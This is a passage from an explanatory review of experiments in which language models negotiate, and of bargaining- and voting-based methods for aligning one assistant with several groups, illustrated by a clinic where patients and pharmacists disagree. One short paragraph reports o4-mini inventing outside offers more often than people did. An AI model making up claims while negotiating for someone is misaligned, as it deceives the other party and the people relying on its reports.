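The largest experiment suggests that speaking order is not the main problem. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The most capable models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, are newer than those in the camera and house experiments but older than the GPT-5.6-Sol in Yang and colleagues' tests of conflicting instructions.

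A seller and a buyer had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They alternated offers for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduced their profits by factors both sides knew. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to games with private information. In this equilibrium, each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly as offers are made and refused.

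In the main experiment, both sides used the same model. The table reports efficiency, which is the fraction of the largest possible joint profit that the parties captured, before subtracting any loss from delay. It separately reports the buyer's share of the captured profit.

| Comparison | Efficiency | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer proposes first / seller proposes first | 94.8% / 96.1% | 54% / 53% |
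| Buyer more patient / seller more patient | 95.5% / 95.0% | 71% / 40% |
| Most capable models / least capable | 98.9% / 91.0% | 61% / 46% |
| GPT-5.2 / Qwen3-Max | 98.2% / 98.7% | 38% / 91% |

Proposing first gained the buyer about one percentage point, and even the equilibrium predicts an average advantage of only about four. The order also had little effect on other outcomes. The parties agreed in 98.4% of negotiations when buyers opened and 99.4% when sellers did.

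Opening offers still predicted final payments. Among buyers with the same level of demand, the correlation between the first payment proposed and the final payment was 0.63 to 0.69 when buyers opened and 0.48 to 0.73 when sellers opened. This is compatible with the tiny effect of who opened, because greedy and generous openings may offset each other on average. But the correlations pool nine models, so they may arise because some models both open and finish high.

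Such correlations can be misleading. In the same study, when buyers opened, the first and final quantities had a correlation of 0.91, but within each level of demand the correlation was 0.35 or less. Buyers who needed more asked for more and got more, so most of the overall correlation reflected their interests. Price weights can't explain the car results in this way, because they barely predicted the price, but differences in the other nine terms might explain part of those results.

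Patience had the largest effect of the factors that Liang and Xu varied within each model, though a smaller one than theory predicts. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, buyers got 40%, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. With the discount factors reversed, they got 71%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. People in the shrinking-pie experiments also stayed closer to equal shares than the theory predicts. Buyer type, first proposer, patience and capability together explain only 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation. These four factors don't include which company built the model.

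The models also took longer to agree than theory predicts, averaging about three rounds against 1.25 in equilibrium. In theory, a seller who opens should propose terms that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and let a low-demand buyer make a counteroffer. The models' opening offers instead averaged 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the efficient quantities of 80 and 40. Some high-demand buyers pretended to have low demand, as the theory predicts, but they did so least often when they were least patient, whereas the theory predicts they would do so most often then.

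### The same model on both sides

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a clinic. Each model bargained against itself, so neither side had a better negotiator, but buyers got 38% with GPT-5.2 and 91% with Qwen3-Max. Giving patients and pharmacists identical programs would remove any difference in skill, but the program might still bargain less hard for one group than the other. Liang and Xu point out that buyers and sellers had different instructions, so these shares don't reflect the models alone, but a clinic's instructions for its two groups would also differ.

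These differences between companies' models remained when the researchers let the agents exchange only numbers. They also remained when the instructions no longer mentioned any loss from delay. Persuasive language and patience therefore can't fully explain them.

Pairing different models adds another imbalance. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35%; when they swapped roles, the buyer got 52%. Among the strongest models from different companies, swapping roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points. General ability did not reliably predict how much a model would get. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller against the other two companies' flagships, although when it played itself it was about as efficient as they were.

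More capable models did make fewer deals that left one party with an expected loss. The least capable group did so in 19% of agreements, despite an instruction to refuse such deals, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the top group. A simple check of each deal against both parties' fallbacks would catch these errors with any model, but it wouldn't catch a deal that gives one side 91% of the gains, because both sides still do better than their fallbacks.

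A clinic could check for this kind of bias by swapping the two groups' models. If both groups use the same model, the clinic could instead swap the utilities in the two roles' instructions.

### People in the same games

The models would replace human bargainers, so people are the obvious comparison. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used data from an earlier experiment in which people negotiated over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. The researchers gave the same task to four small OpenAI models. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations.

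People settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint. In conversation, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. Exchanging bare numbers instead of messages changed these figures by at most $500.

To compare how the parties conceded, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers,

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

where x is the round and y the offer. The steepest part of the curve lasts about 1.32/|a| rounds. With T rounds in total, their rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T). It is close to 1 if a party makes nearly all its concessions in one short burst, and close to 0 if it gives ground steadily throughout.

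| Negotiator | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 0.58 |

The models conceded in bursts as sellers, much as people did, but far more steadily as buyers. Model buyers still got better prices than human buyers, so the index measures when a party concedes, not how much. The paper uses "anchor" both for d, the centre of the fitted curve, and for a party's opening offer, so its finding that model buyers "anchor" at $225,000 is not direct evidence about their first offers.

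Shah and colleagues also changed each side's bargaining position by varying its alternatives and time pressure. With o4-mini and a full description of the house, the median price was $226,300 when the seller was in a strong position and $235,000 when the buyer was, although theory predicts that a strong seller should get a higher price. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. If a clinic's negotiators behaved like this, the pharmacists' phone line might not affect the policy, or might even shift it in the wrong direction.

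A simpler explanation for some of these prices is that the models may have settled on a number that appeared in both sides' instructions. The printed prompts for these scenarios gave buyers a target of $225,000, which was also the seller's minimum. Any figure in a group's briefing, such as the current level of detail, could influence negotiators in a similar way before anyone has made an offer.

The models could also be dishonest about their alternatives. In the original task, o4-mini invented an outside offer 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. So a false claim about a group's fallback could come from the program negotiating for it as well as from the group itself.

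Models can match people's results while bargaining quite differently. In Qian, Zhu and colleagues' *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player valued the chips differently and knew only its own values. The researchers recruited 216 people and repeated their games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program that updated its estimates of the other players' values after each response.

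In the version with three kinds of chip, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gains and language models up to 62%. The purpose-built program did best, reaching up to 80% across the versions of the game. It proposed trades that strongly favoured itself, and the other players often refused them. People proposed trades that looked fair, but the other players often refused those too. GPT-4o offered generous terms, which the other players usually accepted.

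Qian and colleagues put only one kind of player in each group, so they didn't test how generous models fare against greedy ones. The generous models would probably do badly. If so, a stakeholder group that sent a purpose-built program to the clinic's talks could take advantage of one that relied on an ordinary language model.

### First proposals in rule-making

Few experiments have models negotiate over rules instead of prices. In Hota and Jokinen's *NomicLaw* (2025), models drafted laws for problems such as a self-driving car's collision. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The agent whose proposal won earned ten points. Some groups contained ten different open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and Qwen3, while others contained five copies of one model.

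Hota and Jokinen report that the first proposer's rule prevailed at a rate of 0.12 in the mixed groups and 0.25 in the single-model groups. They conclude that first movers have more influence among identical models. But the mixed groups had ten agents and the single-model groups had five, so if every agent had an equal chance, the rates would be 0.10 and 0.20. Group size therefore accounts for most of the difference. With only 24 mixed runs and 40 single-model runs, the rest could easily be chance. It is also unclear who counts as the first mover when every agent proposes a rule in every round.

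Which model wrote a proposal mattered much more. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 rounds with mixed groups, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each, and 30 had no winner. The agents represented no one and had no stake in the law's content, so the experiment can't show whether the winning rules served any group's interests. But it suggests that a group could lose a vote on policy because its model is less persuasive.

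### From prices to an assistant's replies

Anchoring on a price needs a number that later offers can stay close to. The clinic's level of detail x is such a number, so the camera results are at least relevant to it. They are less relevant to a choice from a short list of behaviours, where an opening proposal can't move the agreement partway towards it. If the groups negotiate over a written policy, the first draft might have more influence than a first price because everyone else would be editing it, but none of these experiments tested that.

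House prices also come with familiar reference points, such as the asking price and the habit of splitting the difference. Dosing detail has no such reference points, so the first number proposed might have more influence. Models have also been trained to be careful with medical advice, so a model might argue the pharmacists' case more willingly than the patients', a bias that a car sale wouldn't reveal.

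For packages of requests, the uncompensated concessions in the car experiment probably matter more than the price result. A pharmacists' program that gave up painkillers without getting kidney doses in return would lose the benefit of bargaining over both together. Telling both sides each other's priorities brought the car deals closer to efficiency, though it didn't help sellers, so a clinic might share that information with both programs.

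Software makes these problems easy to test for, since a clinic could run the same dispute hundreds of times. If a different opening number changes the policy more than a real change in the pharmacists' preferences does, the clinic has no good reason to adopt the agreement.

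## Negotiation as a training method

Groups at a clinic could first agree on how detailed the assistant's replies should be, and engineers could then fine-tune it to follow that agreement. Some researchers instead make negotiation part of training, where it gradually changes the model's parameters. Nobody then has to write a policy for every kind of request, but patients and pharmacists also have no written agreement to inspect.

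*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats training objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the bargaining parties. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) has two copies of a model negotiate from opposed positions and trains the model on the outcome. Two related proposals do not involve training. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses several objectives to steer a trained model as it writes, and *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) adjusts the weight given to each group of people.

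| Work | Parties | Concession | What ends the process | Order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Training objectives | Training ignores part of one objective's loss when the others gain | A fixed amount of training | None; all objectives count at once |
| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | Two copies of a model with opposed personas | Any change of position in the conversation | An AI judge finds agreement, or seven turns pass | None reported; the copy in training always speaks first |
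| Chen and colleagues | Training objectives | No formal concession; each objective chooses how much incentive to offer | The incentives stop changing | None; all objectives choose at once |
| Mushkani and colleagues | Groups of residents | A shift of weight from one group to another | The weights nearly stop changing, or ten rounds pass | None; all groups' weights change at once |

### Tolerating temporary losses

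In ordinary training with several objectives, the model writes a reply, and a separate reward model for each objective scores it. For every token (a word or part of a word), the training program estimates an advantage Aₖ, which is how much better the token is for objective k than expected. It multiplies each advantage by an importance weight wₖ, adds the results, and makes the token more likely if the total is positive.

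Tan and colleagues argue that this can leave a model stuck in a poor compromise, because the way to a better one passes through replies that are temporarily worse for some objective. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, therefore discounts some losses. It first adds up how much the other objectives gain from the token,

S₋ₖ = Σ wⱼAⱼ / ‖w₋ₖ‖, summed over every objective j except k,

where ‖w₋ₖ‖ is the square root of the sum of the others' squared weights. If objective k loses and the others gain overall, its loss is multiplied by

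mₖ = 2 / (1 + e^(S₋ₖ/τ)).

Otherwise, mₖ is 1. Training then uses Σ wₖmₖAₖ instead of the plain weighted sum. The more the other objectives gain, the less objective k's loss counts, and a smaller τ makes this discount steeper.

In the clinic example, each group's reward is its utility, x for one group and √(1−x) for the other, and both groups have equal weight. The plain weighted sum is highest at x = 0.75. Suppose the model usually answers at that level and now tries a different level. The table treats each reply as a single token.

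| New reply | Patients' advantage | Pharmacists' advantage | Plain weighted sum | With the discount, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.65 | −0.100 | +0.092 | −0.004 | +0.032 |
| x = 0.85 | +0.100 | −0.113 | −0.006 | +0.037 |

Ordinary training would discourage both replies, but the discounted version encourages them because each pleases one group and the other group's loss hardly counts. On these numbers, the assistant would move towards a mixture of barer and fuller answers. Pharmacists like that mixture less on average than a steady 0.75, and patients like it no better.

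The discount also doesn't depend on the size of the loss. At τ = 0.01, the reply at 0.85 would still be encouraged even if it were a thousand times worse for pharmacists. A party in this negotiation has no fallback and can't refuse.

Tan and colleagues prove that their method keeps moving at points where the objectives' pulls cancel out and ordinary training would stall. They call such a point a trap if worsening one objective could still improve the others. In the clinic, x = 0.75 is a good compromise, but it also fits this definition because more detail would help patients. Their proof that the move is an improvement assumes that the weighted sum curves upwards in the direction of the move. In the clinic it curves downwards, so any move away from 0.75 lowers it. The theorem therefore shows that the method can escape bad compromises, without showing that it can distinguish them from good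 ones.

They also prove that training eventually settles, assuming the advantages shrink as it nears a stable point. They acknowledge that the discount might stay active for a long time in practice.

### Results, and a setting that picks the winner

In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to be helpful and harmless, weighting the two goals equally. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then graded replies to 500 test prompts on a scale from 0 to 10.

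| Training method | Helpful | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 5.71 | 9.28 | 7.49 |
| One objective only (the better of two models) | 5.79 | 8.47 | 7.13 |
| GAPO, which looks for updates that help every objective | 5.18 | 8.87 | 7.03 |
| RiC, which puts the desired scores in the prompt | 4.41 | 8.56 | 6.49 |
| Rewarded soups, which averages separately trained models | 4.03 | 8.33 | 6.18 |

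The new method came close to the best helpfulness score and had the best harmlessness score, so on this measure it found a better compromise. Removing the discount made the rewards level off at a lower value. The researchers also varied the importance weights to produce a range of compromises, then measured hypervolume. This is the size of the region of outcomes that a method's results match or beat. On a second dataset, the new method's hypervolume was about 31.7% larger than RiC's. The reported margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, so it is hard to know how repeatable these gains are.

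A smaller test is more worrying for a clinic. When the objectives were humour and helpfulness, raising τ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the humour reward from 0.97 to 1.69 and cut the helpfulness reward from 1.71 to 0.83. A technical setting that stakeholders are unlikely to ask about therefore changed which objective scored higher. Some of this may be chance, since the scores fluctuate as τ rises further. The appendix lists τ = 0.5 as the training setting, which had the lowest combined reward of the five values tried in this test.

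None of this is an interest test, because changing the importance weights affects how much an objective counts but not which replies its reward model scores highly.

Another approach treats each training update as a bargain between objectives. Nash-MTL chooses the update that maximises the product of the objectives' estimated gains, so in principle each small step helps all of them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared Nash-MTL with eight other ways of combining objectives, training small models to solve maths problems correctly, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nash-MTL made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, as did every other method that learned anything. On Qwen3-1.7B, Nash-MTL and most of the others improved all three. Whether every objective improved depended more on the starting model than on the bargaining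 rule.

Lu and Jiang trace the losses to objectives that are easy to improve. An update tends to improve an objective if replies that score well on it also score well overall, and easy objectives can dominate the overall score. Their remedy raises the weight of an objective that is falling behind. Final accuracy was 0.435 with this remedy and 0.358 with a plain weighted sum, though accuracy still ended below its peak. They didn't test Pareto-Lenient Consensus.

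### Several principals steering one model

Common agency is an economic model of several employers, called principals, who each pay the same worker to do what they want. Chen and colleagues make each objective a principal and the language model the worker. At every token, each principal offers an incentive for each of the 50 likeliest candidates. The incentive can't be negative or exceed the principal's own reward for that candidate, multiplied by a weight that the user sets. The model then picks each candidate with probability proportional to

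π₀ e^(Y/τ),

where π₀ is the candidate's usual probability and Y is the total incentive for it. A principal's payoff is its expected reward minus the incentives it expects to pay, so it has a reason to hold back.

Suppose the clinic's assistant is about to write either a dose or a referral, each with a usual probability of 50%, and τ is 0.1, as in the main experiments. The dose is worth 0.5 to patients and the referral 0.3 to pharmacists. In equilibrium, patients offer 0.21 and pharmacists 0.15, and the assistant writes the dose 65% of the time. If both groups offered their full values, it would write the dose 88% of the time.

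The principals revise their incentives simultaneously, so none of them speaks first. The result also responds to their interests, since the dose would appear only half the time if the referral were worth 0.5 to pharmacists. But it depends on the scale of the scores too. Doubling all the pharmacists' scores, which would leave the Nash solution unchanged, cuts the dose's frequency from 65% to 42%. Splitting the pharmacists into two principals, each with half the value, raises it to 73%, because each relies on the other to provide the incentive. A second seat therefore reduces the pharmacists' influence, whereas it increased their influence under the Nash solution.

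Chen and colleagues state that the game always has exactly one equilibrium policy, which maximises the weighted rewards minus penalties for departing from the base model. The clinic example has one equilibrium, but their formula would put the dose at 50% instead of 65%. The proof of the formula treats a term as constant although it changes with the policy, so the general claim needs a better argument. They also don't prove that their algorithm always reaches an equilibrium.

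The method did well in experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness. With Alpaca-7B, an older model, its hypervolume was 261.26, compared with 114.05 for the best alternative. However, setting τ to 0.1 multiplies the incentives by ten, and Chen and colleagues don't report results for a plain weighted sum with the same setting. Some of the gain may come from the larger incentives rather than the negotiation. With humour as a third objective, the hypervolume rose only from 7.17 to 7.26, and it fell when harmlessness and humour were the only objectives.

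This approach needs no retraining once the reward models exist, so a clinic could change the groups' weights overnight. But it has to solve a game at every token, and it took 67 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 to 22 seconds for two of the alternatives.

### Two personas and a judge

Anantaprayoon and colleagues train a model on conversations in which two copies of Qwen3-14B take opposed personas and discuss a dilemma. They used Gemini-3-Pro to write 1,100 dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get a hospital's last ventilator, and 25 pairs of personas, such as one that minimises spending and one that insists on premium resources. Each copy is told to stick to its persona's aim, take account of the other's, and increase "collective agency", which the researchers define as the growth of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality together.

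After each turn, GPT-4o-mini judges whether the two copies have agreed on one concrete plan. If they have, the first copy writes up the solution, and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 for collective agency. If seven turns pass without an agreement, the score is 0. Only the first copy learns, and the researchers keep replacing the second with the first copy's latest version.

The training program runs eight conversations for each dilemma, subtracts the group's average score from each conversation's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven conversations reach a deal that scores 4 and one fails, each deal gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The model becomes more likely to talk as it did in the deals and much less likely to talk as it did in the failure. The update applies to the conversation, not the final write-up, because the aim is to improve the negotiating.

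During training, the rate of agreement on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers then used GPT-5.2 to compare the models' solutions for 100 new conflicts. They gave it each pair of answers in both orders and counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times.

| Conflict resolution | Win rate, most likely wording | Win rate, sampled wording |
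|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation, against the original model | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Trained by negotiation, against a model trained on collective agency alone | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Trained on collective agency alone, against the original model | 39.8% | 41.8% |

Training on the collective objective alone made the model worse at resolving conflicts, and training by negotiation made it better. The 57.1% result is weak evidence because it varied by about ten points across three runs, but the 63.0% result varied by less than three points. Scores on general tests of instruction-following, mathematics and science stayed about the same.

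It isn't clear that the negotiating caused the improvement, because Anantaprayoon and colleagues didn't separate its effect from the effects of practising on dilemmas or seeing opposed personas. They also note that faster deals may be premature compromises, which is a danger when almost any deal scores higher than failing to reach one.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard the results are to judge. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison, and the personas favour confidentiality and justice. The trained model suggests guiding the client to confess voluntarily, claiming this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". The original model suggests disclosure through a legal intermediary. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's answer and criticised the original's for overpromising exoneration, though both did this. Neither quoted answer covers what the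 therapist should do if the client refuses, which is when confidentiality and justice actually conflict.

Speaking order could matter a great deal in this design because the first speaker also writes the final answer. One test would swap which persona speaks first. Another would have the second speaker write the answer, to separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of writing the answer.

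### Do personas stand in for stakeholders?

The score for collective agency doesn't measure how well either persona did. If pharmacists cared twice as much about dosing errors, their persona might argue differently, but the standard for a good answer would stay the same. That standard also favors one side, because the scoring instructions tell the judge to give a low mark to the "suppression of understanding or choice". An assistant that withheld doses might therefore score badly whatever the pharmacists' reasons. The instructions also tell the judge to score solutions that benefit everyone above compromises. That makes sense when such a solution exists, but no change in x helps both of the clinic's groups, so the model might learn to describe a compromise as a win for everyone.

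The personas are also thin. One pair disagrees about whether to write a formal memo or a friendly message, and another about whether plans should be orderly or random. Training draws a pair from the library for each dilemma, so the pair that disagrees about memos could end up debating who gets the last ventilator. This may be useful practice in reaching agreement, but it teaches the model little about what patients or pharmacists want.

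The scores are noisy. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the solutions with the same instructions, its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with GPT-4o-mini's, though they agreed closely with the scores it gave on a second attempt. Anantaprayoon and colleagues reply that training needs only the right ranking, and that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's. But training ranks eight individual conversations about the same dilemma, and with a correlation that low, those rankings will often be wrong.

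Other researchers train a negotiator to do well for one party, which is closer to what a stakeholder group would want from its delegate. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models this way. In a job negotiation, the share of agreements that gave the worker their preferred workplace rose from 39% to 68–72%. In price haggling, the models stopped revealing their limits, opened with aggressive offers and conceded slowly. Training therefore made these delegates better at representing their side and taught them to exploit anchoring, which already appeared to influence untrained negotiators.

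The training reward can also set a party's fallback implicitly, through the payoff for reaching no deal. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a seller that receives its own utility if a deal closes and a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty is worse than the seller's worst possible contract, so the seller is always better off accepting a terrible deal than walking away. If a clinic trained the pharmacists' delegate this way, the delegate would bargain as if the pharmacists had no phone line to fall back on, and the pharmacists wouldn't be told.

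A model trained on a shared score might work better as a mediator. It could draft concrete options for real patients and pharmacists to accept or reject, so nobody would have to assume that the model's personas represented those people.

### What Montreal residents disagreed about

Mushkani and colleagues started with 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, seniors, LGBTQIA2+ people and immigrants. They interviewed 28 of them about public spaces, had 17 rank street images, and had 12 rate 20 street scenes from 1 to 4, first alone and then in discussion groups of three to five.

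Discussion settled some disagreements about facts, such as whether a street had a ramp, but disagreements about values persisted. Wheelchair users rated one street 1 for accessibility, while some LGBTQIA2+ participants rated it 4. Seniors tended to dislike the lively streets that LGBTQIA2+ participants often favoured. The rating data cover only about two people per group, so they can't show what seniors or wheelchair users in general think. They do suggest that a clinic should settle the facts before bargaining starts, for instance by measuring how often the assistant gets doses wrong.

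Mushkani and colleagues propose the bargaining mechanism, but the residents never used it. It would give each group a weight, pick the best option under those weights, check for remaining disagreements and adjust the weights, guided by a rule such as Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In a version left to future work, each group would have a language model agent to speak for it.

A small prototype used six groups' ratings of one street for inclusivity. The ratings were 3.0, 2.0, 1.7, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.7, an average of 2.067. Two rounds of reweighting changed the result to 2.224 and then 2.204. Residents had settled on 2.6 in their own discussion, so the prototype moved about a quarter of the way from the average to the rating they had agreed on.

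The prototype contains no offers or fallbacks. Its published weights fit a rule in which a group's new weight is halfway between its old weight and its share of the total disagreement. The group furthest from the consensus therefore gains the most influence, which protects minorities but rewards exaggeration. If the group that gave 3.0 had claimed 4.0, the first round's result would have risen by 0.35, twice as much as under a plain average. With two groups and equal starting weights, both are always equally far from the average, so the weights never change. If the clinic's patients asked for x = 1 and its pharmacists for x = 0, the rule would return 0.5 however strongly either group felt.

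## Bargaining compared with averaging, protecting the worst-off and voting

If the clinic can estimate the groups' utilities, it can put them into a formula instead of holding talks, so the order of offers can't affect the result. But several formulas are available, and they can yield different assistant behaviours for the same groups.

### Four rules on one table

Suppose a patient asks about a dose. The four behaviours and the values patients and pharmacists give them are the same as in the earlier example. Doctors now join as another group. They like full answers, which save them phone calls, and dislike warnings, which lead to more calls. Each group gets 0 without a deal and values its favourite behaviour at 1.

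| Behaviour | Patients | Pharmacists | Doctors | Average | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | **0.70** | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.216 | **0.45** |
| Referral | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 | **0.240** | 0.40 |
| No answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.10 |

Averaging selects the full answer, maximizing the Nash product selects the referral, and maximizing the smallest gain selects the warning. A majority vote also selects the full answer, because patients and doctors both rank it first.

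*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) explains that the three calculations belong to one family. Each adds up u^(1−α)/(1−α) over the groups for every behaviour and selects the behaviour with the largest total, where u is a group's utility and α measures aversion to inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the average, letting it approach 1 gives the Nash product, and a very large α protects the worst-off group. In this table, the full answer wins when α is below about 0.23, the referral when it is between about 0.23 and 1.86, and the warning when it is higher.

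The rules also need different information.

| Rule | Choice | What the clinic must know |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | Full answer | Utilities on a scale common to all groups |
| Nash product | Referral | Each group's utilities on its own scale, and its fallback |
| Largest minimum gain | Warning | Utilities on a common scale, and fallbacks |
| Majority vote | Full answer | Rankings |

If the pharmacists' values were twice as large, averaging would choose the referral instead of the full answer. If they were half as large, the worst-off rule would choose the referral instead of the warning. The Nash product chooses the referral in every case. Setting the value of every group's favourite to 1 assumes that getting one's way matters equally to everyone, so it isn't a neutral way to fix the scale.

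Fallbacks also affect the rules differently. If the pharmacists have a phone line worth 0.5, the full answer leaves them worse off than no deal. Averaging and majority voting still select that answer, while the Nash product and the worst-off rule select the referral.

Voting has the least demanding requirements, but it can't account for how strongly anyone feels. Its result can also depend on which behaviours are on the list. In a Borda count, each group gives a behaviour one point for every behaviour it ranks lower. Here the full answer and the referral tie with six points each. If the clinic removes "no answer" from the list, the full answer wins four to three. If it instead adds a second way of refusing that every group ranks just below the first, the referral wins nine to eight, because the pharmacists rank both refusals above the full answer.

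### Preference training as a vote

Developers usually have comparisons, in which a person sees two replies and picks one, and rarely have a table of utilities. Standard training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pools these comparisons into one reward for the model to maximise. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this amounts to a Borda count if nothing keeps the model close to its starting version. A Borda count picks the reply that wins the largest share of its comparisons, so the result can depend on which other replies are in the data.

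Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses the same kind of data differently. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a policy that no rival policy can beat in more than half of comparisons:

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a reply from π to one from π′. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. It isn't Nash bargaining, although both ideas carry John Nash's name. The players are candidate policies, not stakeholders. One policy's gain is the other's loss, so they have nothing to agree on, and the game has no fallback. In the clinic, NLHF would give the full answer every time, because that answer beats each alternative by two groups to one.

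NLHF mixes replies when majority preferences form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, 32% of people prefer reply 2 to reply 1, 34% prefer 1 to 3, and 34% prefer 3 to 2, and everyone is otherwise indifferent. These percentages are one case of their general formula. RLHF would always give reply 1. If the first group grew to 34% and the others each shrank to 33%, RLHF would always give reply 2. NLHF gives each reply about a third of the time in both cases, so a small change in the population causes only a small change in the policy.

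### How far training can fall short

Comparisons give little information about how strong a strong preference is. Gölz and colleagues assume that a person prefers reply x to reply y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where a larger β means that choices follow utilities more reliably. If β = 10 and the clinic's three groups are equally large, the full answer beats the referral in 66.0% of comparisons. If the referral's utility advantage for the pharmacists shrank from 0.9 to 0.4, this figure would rise only to 66.6%.

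Gölz and colleagues call the resulting shortfall distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 this is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best average utility. NLHF reaches this bound. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. When training has to keep the model close to its starting version, as it normally does, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the training data pair up replies unfavourably.

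These are worst cases, and results for actual populations may be much better. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested NLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it got about 78% of what its own best fixed policy would have given it. Training used only one simulated comparison per respondent.

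Pooling also discards the record of who made each comparison. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with two equally large groups. One values replies A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pooled comparisons, all three replies look equally good, so training may pick A or C and leave one group with nothing. Zhong and colleagues instead estimate each group's rewards separately and then combine them with a chosen rule. The Nash product and the worst-off rule both pick B, but a simple sum can't distinguish the replies because each totals 1.

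This approach makes the choice of rule explicit. It requires data on which group each rater belongs to, and it assumes that raters answer honestly.

### Do people prefer the Nash product?

Moore and colleagues tested which rule people find more intuitive. They recruited US adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 102 participants in each of four conditions. Participants imagined a health department choosing among three proposals that affected three equally large groups, and had to pick the "best compromise". The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or medical costs, or added years of life.

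In one scenario, one proposal saved two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. The first proposal's savings have the larger sum, and the second's have the larger product. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart showing the sum as an area, a chart showing the product as a volume, or both.

When the Nash product and the sum favored different proposals, participants who saw only numbers chose the product's proposal in 116 of 216 responses (54%) and the sum's in 37 (17%). With charts, the product's share rose to between 67% and 76%. It rose even when participants saw only the chart of the sum, so the increase wasn't simply due to showing participants a chart of the product.

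The answers based on numbers alone are harder to interpret because many of those participants may have struggled with the task. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of them chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

The design of the main scenarios also limits what they show, because every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. With equal groups and these values, the two rules lead to clearly different choices in only one kind of case, where one proposal gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, and another gives 51 to all three. The Nash product selects the second proposal, but so would someone who cared only about equality or only about the worst-off group.

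Moore and colleagues ran a second set of scenarios with outcomes drawn from the full range from 1 to 101, and found the same trend. Participants also preferred the Nash product's choices to those of the worst-off rule and of a sum with a penalty for inequality. This is better evidence for the Nash product itself, although the second set used only numbers, the format participants had found hardest.

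The study shows that many Americans dislike a compromise that gives one group almost nothing, which is a reason to be wary of averaging in the clinic. It doesn't show that the Nash product is fair, because a popular rule can still treat a minority badly and the participants had no stake in the outcome. Every group also started from zero, so the study didn't test the most disputed feature of the Nash solution, which is that a group with a better fallback gets a better deal. And because all the groups gained in the same units, such as dollars or days, it couldn't test the product's main technical advantage, which is that it works without a common unit.

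### Separating the estimates from the weights

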